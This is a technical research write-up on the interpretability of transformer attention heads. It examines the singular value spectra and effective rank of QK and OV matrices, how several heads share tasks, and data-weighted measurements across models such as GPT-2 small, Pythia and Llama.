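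In Pythia-160m, the pattern developed during training in heads that take part in the IOI task, though more strongly in some than in others. One to four components typically accounted for a head's attention to a token. Rotating the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values removed this sparsity, so it came from the vectors' directions and not from a concentrated spectrum. The largest terms often came from components with some of the smallest singular values, much as the inhibition signal in GPT-2 small didn't run through the strongest components.

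The figure of one to four somewhat overstates the sparsity because it is the smallest number of terms that add up to at least the total, and negative terms can make the total small. If six components contribute 3, 3, 3, −2, −2 and −2, the total is 3, so the count is one even though all six matter. The rotation test used a different measure of sparsity that doesn't have this problem.

Sparsity also can't show that each component matches one feature. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* suggests that if a head's features are only nearly perpendicular, each is more likely to be a mixture of a few singular vectors than a single one. Such mixtures would also produce sparse sums, and they would let a head recognise more features than it has dimensions.

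### From QK matrices to OV matrices

Most of the algebra for a single pair carries over to an OV matrix. Suppose a head should respond to y_1 in the attended token by raising what a later part of the model reads along r_1, while leaving its readings along r_2, r_3 and so on unchanged. The matrix with the smallest squared error is

(Σ_R⁻¹ r_1)(Σ_Y⁻¹ y_1)ᵀ

where Σ_R is the sum of r_i r_iᵀ. The directions that later parts read have taken the place of the attending token's features. A head with one such job still has one component, and the same correction applies to both its read and write directions. This assumes that later parts of the model respond linearly, which MLPs do not.

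The argument is weaker when a head has several jobs. Its singular vectors can match several features only if the features it reads are perpendicular to each other, the directions it writes are also perpendicular to each other, and the strengths differ from one feature to the next. The rest of the model also uses the write directions, so they may not be arranged to suit one head. In the experiments with 20 pairs, the target scores declined from one pair to the next, which kept the singular values distinct. A head that copies 20 features equally well has 20 equal singular values, which makes its singular vectors arbitrary, so alignment is least likely in the heads that copy most evenly.

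The uniqueness proof doesn't carry over to OV matrices. Each head has its own softmax, so a target attention pattern can determine its QK matrix. But the layer adds the outputs of its OV matrices together, so the training data constrain only their sum. If two heads have the same attention pattern, one can add any matrix to one head's OV matrix and subtract it from the other's without changing the layer's output.

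The sparsity test could still work. One would choose a direction r that a later part of the model reads, such as the difference between the unembedding vectors of two names, and check whether a few components account for most of what the head writes along r. Random rotations of the singular vectors would again serve as a control. The same head may look sparse for some choices of r and not for others.

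A few small models allow a direct check of OV matrices. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) trained a transformer on multiplication in a monoid, an algebraic structure whose elements needn't have inverses. One head's OV matrix acted roughly as a low-rank projection, keeping the part of the input in the subspace needed for the answer and discarding the rest. An ideal orthogonal projection works like the earlier copying matrix diag(1, 1, 0, 0), so such a head copies only within a few dimensions.

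### Ten answers from two heads

Two heads whose outputs are added together can divide a task in a way that neither head's OV matrix shows. An early toy model from Anthropic used patterns in which the correct output depends on the token that a head writes to, which isn't an input to the head's OV matrix. The model turned out to use one head to write a default answer and another to cancel that answer when it was wrong.

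Two other researchers then built a task called OV-coherent. The head always writes to the same token, but the right output depends on two earlier tokens together. Each text contains two signal tokens from 1 to 4, which may be equal, among irrelevant ones, and ends in the token 0. Each of the 10 possible unordered pairs has its own answer. A model with one attention layer, two heads of size 5 and no MLP solved the task perfectly.

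Each head learned a strict order of preference. Head 0 attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. Head 1 used the reverse order, 1, 4, 3, 2. So when the two signal tokens differed, each head attended to a different one. Each head then raised the scores of the answers that were still possible given the token it had attended to. For example, if head 1 attends to 4, there can't be a 1 in the text, so it doesn't need to raise the score of the answer for the pair 1 and 4.

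The table gives an idealised version, in which "14" means the answer for the pair 1 and 4. The trained heads deviated from it, especially head 0.

| Attended token | Answers head 0 raises | Answers head 1 raises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| 2 | 12, 22, 23, 24 | 22 |
| 3 | 13, 33, 34 | 23, 33 |
| 4 | 14, 44 | 24, 34, 44 |

If the text contains 3 and 4, head 0 attends to 3 and head 1 attends to 4. Both heads raise the answer 34, and at most one head raises any other answer. The same is true of all 10 pairs.

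Suppose each head adds 1 to every answer in its list. The four lists of a head don't overlap, so each attended token has its own component. The component's singular value is the square root of the number of answers in that token's list, so the four values are 2, 1.73, 1.41 and 1. In head 1, the component with the largest singular value is the least informative, because it reads token 1 and leaves four possible answers, while the component with the smallest reads token 2 and leaves only one. Head 1 attends to 2 only when the other signal token is also 2, but judging by the OV matrix alone, it seems to ignore most pairs containing 2.

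The two matrices add up to a more regular one, in which each token raises its own repeated pair by 2 and its three other pairs by 1. Its singular values are 3.16, 2.45, 2.45 and 2.45. A commenter pointed out that one head could solve the task with a similar matrix, using 3 and 2 in place of 2 and 1, if it attended equally to both signal tokens. That matrix has rank 4, so the head needs a dimension of at least 4. The trained heads were large enough, but training still split the task between them. The commenter doubted that this counts as superposition, since each head did part of one job rather than several jobs at once, and one of the researchers later largely agreed.

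However, the sum of the idealised matrices can't replace the two heads. A single head with that matrix and equal attention to 3 and 4 would give 33, 34 and 44 the same score. The two-head solution depends partly on where each head attends, and adding the OV matrices loses that information.

The researchers also reduced the head size to 1. Two such heads still reached perfect accuracy on texts with signal tokens, although they sometimes split their attention between tokens in ways that were harder to interpret. Each head had one component, so its effective rank was exactly 1. Together they chose correctly among 10 answers, even though each should have one simple function by the rule of thumb.

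### Splitting a copying job

When heads share an attention pattern, only the sum of their OV matrices matters, and many different sets of matrices give the same sum. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) uses such sums to test what groups of heads copy in a model with known embeddings. Each embedding has separate parts for syntax, variable, operation and value. The paper multiplies each part by a group's summed OV matrix and divides the output's length by the input's. For one pair of heads, the variable part passed through, which fits the paper's proposal that these heads copy a variable's identity. But the ratio measures only how much passes through, so a group that relabelled the variables could get the same result.

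For example, suppose two heads with the same attention pattern have to copy four perpendicular features at strength 1. All the rows in this table give the same output.

| Division of work | Singular values, head A | Singular values, head B | Effective ranks | Sum of all singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copies everything | 1, 1, 1, 1 | none | 4 and none | 4 |
| Two features each | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
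| Every feature at half strength | four values of 0.5 | four values of 0.5 | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| As above, plus opposite terms of size 5 | 5.5, then three of 0.5 | 4.5, then three of 0.5 | 2.1 and 2.3 | 13 |

In the last row, both heads have a dominant component, but the two components nearly cancel. Weight decay discourages this because it penalises the sum of singular values. It doesn't favour any of the first three rows over the others, so on this account a head's effective rank could be 2 or 4 for reasons unrelated to the pair's function.

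A head's function may depend on the course of training. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which all the heads first learn much the same thing, then align one after another with different signal directions.

### Independent processes and shared heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) studies how heads share work when the correct computation is known exactly. It trains transformers on factored sequence processes, which combine several hidden processes into one stream of tokens. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, build one by running five small processes side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Every combination of symbols has its own token number,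 and the tokens themselves don't show that there are five processes. There are 432 of these tokens, plus one that marks the start.

To predict the next token, the model must track each process's hidden state. If the processes are independent, two numbers per process are enough, for a total of 10, while a representation of all the combinations would vary in 242 dimensions. Shai and colleagues found that their models' activations settled into about 10 dimensions, with each process in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. They trained the models without weight decay, so weight decay can't explain the low dimension.

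One might expect a separate head for each subspace. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* finds that this isn't necessary, and describes three arrangements:

- Specialised heads each update one process.
- Composed heads jointly update one process.
- Mixed heads each contribute to several processes.

Which arrangement appears depends on the number of heads, how training proceeds and the generator's eigenvalues. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains that in one-layer models, the eigenvalues determine how an earlier token's relevance changes with distance, and the attention pattern has to reproduce this change.

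A small example shows why heads might mix processes. Suppose a token's effect on the prediction is multiplied by 0.7 per step for process 1 and by −0.3 per step for process 2, so that its sign alternates. Attention weights can't be negative, so no single head can supply the pattern for process 2. Researchers planning an experiment of this kind predicted that these two processes would need three heads. Two are enough in principle if both are mixed. Leaving out the softmax's normalisation, their attention could be as follows:

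| Distance to the attended token | Head A | Head B | Process 1: half of A + B | Process 2: A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.445 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.330 | 0.357 | 0.343 | −0.027 |

Neither head's attention pattern resembles either process. Both heads' OV matrices write to process 1's subspace with strength ½. In process 2's subspace, head A's OV matrix writes with strength 1 and head B's with strength −1. Adding the two heads' outputs gives both processes exactly the right weights.

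The last two columns illustrate the paper's measure, effective subspace attention. It combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV matrices do to a chosen subspace into one number for the heads' total contribution. It can recover the correct computation even when no individual head makes sense. A singular value decomposition of each head's OV matrix can't do this, because it leaves out the attention patterns and treats the heads separately.

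If each process has two dimensions, both OV matrices in the example have singular values 1, 1, ½ and ½ and an effective rank of 3.8, even though one head copies process 2 and the other reverses it. The strongest components in both heads belong to process 2, and they mostly cancel from the second step on. At distance 2, head A contributes 0.535 and head B contributes −0.445, for a sum of 0.09.

If the factors were 0.7 and 0.3, mixing wouldn't be necessary. Each process could have its own head with two equal singular values and an effective rank of 2, but two mixed heads with an effective rank of 3.8 could give the same output.

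### Two meanings of "distributed"

A function can be distributed over many directions within one head or over several heads, and these properties are independent.

| | One head does the job | Several heads share it |
|---|---|---|
| Few directions per head | A head that copies only grammatical number | Two heads of size 1 that choose among 10 answers |
| Many directions per head | A head that copies any token | The mixed heads above |

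A head's effective rank reflects only the number of directions within it, not whether the head does a whole job by itself or shares it with other heads. The claim on the Mechanistic Validity website that a flat spectrum suggests a distributed transformation can therefore apply only to distribution across directions within a head.

There is some evidence that language models spread functions across heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements for single attention layers in an 18-layer transformer. Each replacement had 100,000 features, each of which could move between tokens using any combination of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. A more flexible replacement should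 fit better in any case, and Jermyn and colleagues present the work as preliminary, but the size of the difference suggests that heads often aren't the natural units.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into simpler parts without regard to head boundaries. Most of the parts from the query and key matrices had nonzero weights in every head. According to the paper, this is weak evidence of shared computation, since a nonzero weight may have little effect.

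Jermyn and colleagues also checked whether attention features split into two kinds by the number of OV dimensions they use. A feature that makes one fixed association, such as "keep … in" with "mind", needs only one dimension, while induction needs many. They grouped features that used the same combination of heads and took the size of each group as a rough guide to its dimension. The sizes varied smoothly, with no separate populations for simple associations and broad copying.

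Jermyn and colleagues also tried to divide the layer's work among different heads by training a layer with many more heads to imitate the original. In theory, penalizing the sums of singular values of the QK and OV matrices should give each independent association its own head with one OV component, while keeping induction in a single head with many OV components. OV rank would then be low for fixed associations and high for copying. Some of the new heads appeared to perform specific associations or induction, but the results were messy, which Jermyn and colleagues attributed mostly to training difficulties.

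## What heads carry on real text

In the small models, researchers chose the heads' inputs. On real text the inputs are uneven, and a head may receive almost nothing along some of its strongest read directions. Finding out what a head writes therefore requires combining its weights with its inputs.

### The data-weighted spectrum

At each position, a head applies its OV matrix to a single vector x̄, the average of the stream vectors weighted by the head's attention. Let C be the covariance matrix of x̄ over many positions in some collection of text, so that the input's variance along a direction v is vᵀ C v. The head writes OV x̄, and the covariance of its output is

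OV C OVᵀ

For example, suppose the OV matrix is diag(10, 1), and on some text the two input coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 0.01 and 4. The output variances are then 10² × 0.01 = 1 and 1² × 4 = 4. The second component accounts for 80% of the output's variance on this text, even though its singular value is a tenth of the first's.

The data-weighted spectrum is the list of singular values of OV C^½, from largest to smallest. These equal the square roots of the eigenvalues of OV C OVᵀ. In the example, the weights alone give singular values of 10 and 1, and weighting by the data changes them to 2 and 1, which raises the effective rank from 1.36 to 1.89.

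Weighting by the data can also lower the effective rank. Suppose the OV matrix is the 2 by 2 identity, but the two input coordinates are always equal on real text. The weights have an effective rank of 2, but everything the head writes lies along the line (1, 1), so the data-weighted effective rank is 1. The two spectra are guaranteed to have the same shape only if the inputs vary equally along all the head's read directions, with no correlation between them.

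Using the output covariance also removes an ambiguity in the weights. Folding GPT-2's normalisation scales into W_V changes the weights' spectrum but not the vectors the head writes, so the data-weighted spectrum stays the same. Value biases only add a constant to the output, which the covariance subtracts. Subtracting constants isn't always desirable. Component 11.7.0 in GPT-2 small, for example, writes nearly the same large vector on every pronoun prompt, and a covariance over those prompts would include only the small differences.

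The data-weighted spectrum describes a head on a particular body of text, and it depends on the QK matrix too, because attention determines x̄. If a head always attends to the same special token at the start of a text, x̄ hardly changes and the output variance is close to zero, whatever the OV matrix. The spectrum also pools many positions. A head that writes one of 30 perpendicular directions at each position, all equally often and with equal strength, has a data-weighted effective rank of 29, although it never writes more than one direction at a time. (Subtracting the mean removes one dimension.)

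Computing the spectrum for a head of GPT-2 small takes little more than running the model:

1. Save the head's averaged value vector, W_V x̄, at many positions. It has only 64 numbers.
2. Compute the 64 by 64 covariance matrix K of these vectors.
3. Factor W_O as Q_O T_O, as in the QR method for the weights, and take the square roots of the eigenvalues of T_O K T_Oᵀ.

### Attention layers write into fewer dimensions

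The largest measurements of this kind cover whole layers. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 10 million output vectors at a time, subtracted the mean and calculated the effective rank from the plain singular values. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the attention output had an effective rank of about 2,520, or 62% of the maximum. The figure for MLP outputs and the residual stream was around 90%.

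The table gives the results for the middle layers of other models, as percentages of the width of the residual stream.

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160m, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8b, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |
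| Qwen3-8B, code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row, but the residual stream has the lowest rank of the three in two of the Qwen3 tests.

The unused dimensions also matter little to the model's predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wang, Ge and colleagues replaced the middle layer's attention output with its projection onto its strongest directions. Keeping 39% of the dimensions restored over 99% of the performance that the model loses without this output. MLP outputs needed 95% of their dimensions for the same recovery.

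Part of the gap follows from the shapes of the matrices. If a layer's full output matrix were random and square, and its inputs from the heads were evenly spread, large-matrix approximations would give an effective rank of about 80% of the width. If the value matrices were also random and all heads attended to the same token, the figure would be about 67%, which matches the measured value for GPT-2 small. An MLP in that model has four times as many hidden units as output dimensions, and a random matrix of that shape gives about 97%. Real inputs aren't evenly spread, so the match may be a coincidence, but these estimates make 60% less remarkable than a comparison with 100% suggests.

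Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the output matrix. Let z be the averaged value vectors of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end, and let W_O be the layer's whole output matrix. For any direction e of length one in the residual stream, the output's variance along e is

‖W_Oᵀe‖² × (variance of z along W_Oᵀe)

The first factor measures how strongly W_O writes along e, and the second measures how much the heads supply. The spectrum mostly followed the second factor in the strongest output directions, while its fall among the weakest directions came mainly from the first factor.

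This split depends on how the model divides each head's OV matrix between W_V and W_O. Moving some of the unequal stretching from W_O to W_V would leave the output unchanged, but part of the drop would then seem to come from z. No such change can remove overlap between the directions that different heads write to, which Wang, Ge and colleagues offer as an intuitive explanation. In GPT-2 small, a layer's 12 heads of size 64 have 768 dimensions in total, exactly the width of the residual stream, so the layer can fill the stream only if no head duplicates what the others can write.

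A layer's effective rank therefore doesn't determine the ranks of its heads. An effective rank of 515, the value for GPT-2 small, could come from 12 heads that each write to about 43 dimensions with no overlap, or from 12 heads that each write to all 64 of their dimensions and overlap. The heads' weight spectra could be concentrated in the first case and flat in the second.

Attention patterns also affect how many dimensions a layer writes to. The 32 heads in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B share eight value matrices, each with 128 output dimensions. If all the heads attended to the same token at each position, the layer could write to at most 1,024 dimensions. It reaches an effective rank of about 2,520 only because different heads attend to different tokens.

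### When a head starts to respond to the text

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, follows individual heads through training. At each checkpoint, Xu runs the model on a fixed set of texts and collects each head's output at the position where the model has to answer. Xu then computes the participation ratio of these outputs, which is the version of effective rank based on squared singular values.

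The activations come from before the output matrix W_O, so they are the averaged value vectors W_V x̄. This leaves out any stretching by W_O, and the result can change with the internal coordinates the model happens to use. Multiplying the vectors by W_O first would avoid both problems. The method also appears not to subtract the mean, so a head with a constant output scores 1.

The clearest results come from a 51-million-parameter model with 128 heads of size 32. Xu trained it on simple stories, some of which contained a secret code (one of 512 words) that the model later had to repeat. In one training run, four heads in layer 0 stood out. Their effective rank rose from about 2, when the model had barely begun to learn the task, to between 22 and 25 a few hundred steps later.

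Xu's explanation is that each of these heads first attended to some default position, so its output was nearly the same for every story. Once the head learned to attend to the code word, its output varied with the word. Later in training, these four heads gave the code word 14–27% of their attention, compared with at most about 6% for the other heads in the layer. Removing the four heads lowered accuracy on the task from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect.

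The OV matrix also changed during those steps, and Xu didn't track its spectrum separately. But if the explanation is right, most of the rise came from attention. The effective rank of the OV matrix alone couldn't show whether such a head was writing one default vector or retrieving 512 different words.

At their peak, these heads spread their output over most of their 32 dimensions, even though retrieving a word is easy to describe. This also contradicts the rule of thumb that a simple operation such as copying uses one or two directions. The rough estimate for copying, 2 ln N, gives about 12 dimensions for choosing among 512 words, so 32 were more than enough.

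High rank isn't evidence of copying, however. In Pythia models, heads in layer 0 start with an effective rank of about 60 before they have learned anything, because random attention mixes many different tokens. Many of them later fall to between 2 and 30. To avoid selecting such heads, Xu ranks heads by their total over training:

Σ_t max(PR_t − 1, 0) · Δ log(tokens_t)

PR_t is the measure at checkpoint t, and the last factor is the increase in log training tokens since the previous checkpoint. A head scores highly if its output stays varied for much of training.

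Xu applied this ranking to a model trained on web text and the same size as GPT-2 small. Of the top 30 heads, 14 attended mostly to the current token, nine attended mostly to the previous token, five were induction heads and two had no clear pattern. Removing the top six heads cut accuracy on repeated random tokens from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads from the same layers cut it to 10.6%. Only three of the six were induction heads, and their removal accounted for most of the drop. Xu therefore treats the ranking as a general sign of specialisation and uses attention patterns to find out what a head does.

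The ranking can also miss important heads. In a second run of the 51-million-parameter model, the four heads that stood out were in the last two layers, and removing them lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing the four layer-0 heads from the first run, which didn't stand out in the second, lowered it to 25%. The comparison included no random set of layer-0 heads, so the second drop could be a general effect of damaging that layer. Either way, a head can matter without a large change in rank on the task.

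### Splitting weights by their use

Like SVD, another approach writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, but it uses data to determine them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, six heads of size 128 in each layer and a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

A matrix can be split into more parts than its rank, and the parts needn't be perpendicular, so in principle they can match features in superposition. A second network estimates how necessary each part is at each position in a text. Training pushes most of these estimates towards zero, but removing the unnecessary parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, must leave the model's output nearly unchanged. Training tests this with random combinations and with combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. Unlike the masks trained on GPT-2 small,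 this method also learns the directions.

The decomposition started with 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each position. In layer 1, the value matrices had 226 parts in use and the output matrix had 97, most of them spread over several heads.

Those 97 parts can write to at most 97 dimensions, whereas the shapes of the six heads' matrices would allow 128 dimensions each, or 768 together. If the decomposition is right, most of the dimensions in this layer's weight spectrum are hardly ever needed. Layer 1 is an extreme case, since the other layers use between two and four and a half times as many parts.

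When the model uses only the parts that the decomposition marks as necessary at each position, its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, roughly what the original model achieved after 12% of its training, so some of the discarded directions must be useful. The results also vary with the random seed. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with a different seed, the average cosine between a part and its closest match was only 0.28, although random starting parts scored 0.01. Singular value decomposition gives a more definite answer, but this doesn't make its directions more meaningful.

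### Separate inputs for previous-token heads

The same model has several heads that attend to recent tokens. Head 1.1 does this most strongly, with around 60% of its attention on the previous token. One part of the query matrices and one part of the key matrices produce much of this behaviour, and both extend across heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

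*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* then asks whether these heads carry the same information. For each OV matrix it forms two matrices:

M_read = OVᵀ OV = Σ σ_i² v_i v_iᵀ

M_write = OV OVᵀ = Σ σ_i² u_i u_iᵀ

The similarity between the inputs of heads a and b is

S = trace(M_a M_b) / (‖M_a‖ ‖M_b‖)

where both matrices are the M_read of their heads. Using M_write gives the similarity of their outputs. S is 1 if the two matrices are equal up to scale, and 0 if the heads use perpendicular sets of directions. The projection kernel treats all of a head's directions equally, but S gives most weight to those with large singular values.

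To account for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, the paper first replaces OV with OV Z D. The columns of Z are the principal directions of the residual stream, and the diagonal matrix D holds how much the data vary along each one. M_write then becomes OV C OVᵀ up to a constant factor, which has the same form as the covariance behind the data-weighted spectrum. Here, C describes individual residual stream vectors at positions where a chosen key part matters, whereas the data-weighted spectrum uses the averages that each head's attention produces. The key part for previous-token behaviour matters on 99.8% of tokens, so C covers nearly all the text.

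The comparison covers all six heads in layer 1 except 1.4, which seems to have little previous-token behaviour. Compared with random matrices, the heads' inputs were about as similar to each other or slightly less so, and their outputs were about as similar or slightly more so. The inputs of heads 1.0 and 1.2 were about as similar to those of head 1.1 as random matrices would be, and the other heads' inputs were much less similar. The paper calls these effects "very weak" and concludes only that they weakly suggest separate subspaces. It proposes that several heads together may bring forward more information about the previous token than one head could.

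The result is good evidence against one possibility, that the heads are copies of one another, because their similarity would then be near 1. Whether training has actively separated their inputs is much less clear. Without data weighting, the paper's random value is 128/(768 + 128 + 1), or about 0.143. This assumes the spectrum of a single random value matrix. More generally, if two heads have random orientations, the expected similarity is

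√(P_a P_b) / 768

where P_a and P_b are the participation ratios of their OV matrices. For products of two random factors, P is about 96 and the expected similarity is 0.125. If training had concentrated both heads' spectra to a participation ratio of 64, it would be 0.083. Heads can therefore fall below the paper's baseline just because their spectra are more concentrated, even if the directions they read are unrelated. The data-weighted baseline also uses random matrices, so it has the same problem. Comparing each pair with randomly rotated versions of the same two OV matrices, and weighting those by the data too, would be a better test.

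The result was similar for a second behaviour, in which several heads in the layer attend to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks, using a key part that matters on 16% of tokens. With C restricted to those tokens, the heads again didn't read from very similar subspaces, and their outputs were somewhat more similar than random. The heads do share some inputs. For each head, the researchers listed the five value parts that its OV matrix passes on most strongly. Two parts appeared on all six heads' lists, one for punctuation and symbols and one that separates function words from content words.

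Heads can therefore have a low overall similarity and still share a few inputs. If five heads read mostly separate inputs, each could have a low effective rank while together they carried a detailed copy of the previous token.

### Training heads to have low rank

The replacement layers that Jermyn and colleagues trained, with many more heads than the original, were an attempt to give each head a single job. The penalty on singular values had the form

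(n(QK) · n(OV))^β, with β between ½ and 1

where n is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The limits on β decide which jobs training should separate. Suppose β is 0.75 and all nonzero singular values are 1. One job consists of four unrelated associations, each with its own QK component and its own OV component. The other is induction, with four QK components to find the right token and four OV components to copy it.

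| Job | Penalty in one head | Penalty in four heads |
|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated associations | 16^0.75 = 8 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Induction | 16^0.75 = 8 | 4 × 4^0.75 = 11.3 |

Splitting the associations is more efficient because each new head needs only one QK component, but splitting the copying is less efficient because every new head has to repeat the whole search for the right token. With β below ½, it would be more efficient to merge the associations, and with β above 1, it would be more efficient to split the induction head completely.

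When one head does either job, its OV matrix has four equal singular values and an effective rank of 4. Whether the head has one function or four depends on whether the four OV components share a rule for where to attend, and the OV spectrum doesn't contain that information. A low effective rank would indicate a simple association, and a high one broad copying, only after training has separated unrelated jobs into different heads.

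Ordinary weight decay doesn't produce this separation, because it penalises n(QK) + n(OV), which is 8 for the four associations whether one head handles them or four do. There is therefore no reason to expect the effective ranks of heads in ordinary language models to follow this pattern.

Jermyn and colleagues got messy results from their replacement layers, which were hard to improve because there were many training choices and no clear measure for comparing the outcomes. They think the approach could probably work, though not easily, but they moved on to simpler experiments.

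In one of those experiments, Jermyn and colleagues looked for natural groups of attention features based on how many OV dimensions each feature uses. This number had varied smoothly among features from a single layer, but that might have been a side effect of studying one layer at a time. They therefore trained a dictionary of features on the value vectors of two layers together, both with clear induction heads. At the same accuracy, it needed about half as many active features as separate dictionaries for the two layers, which suggests that some of what attention carries is spread across layers. The number of dimensions per feature again varied smoothly. If the same is true of heads, no particular effective rank separates heads that make fixed associations from heads that copy.
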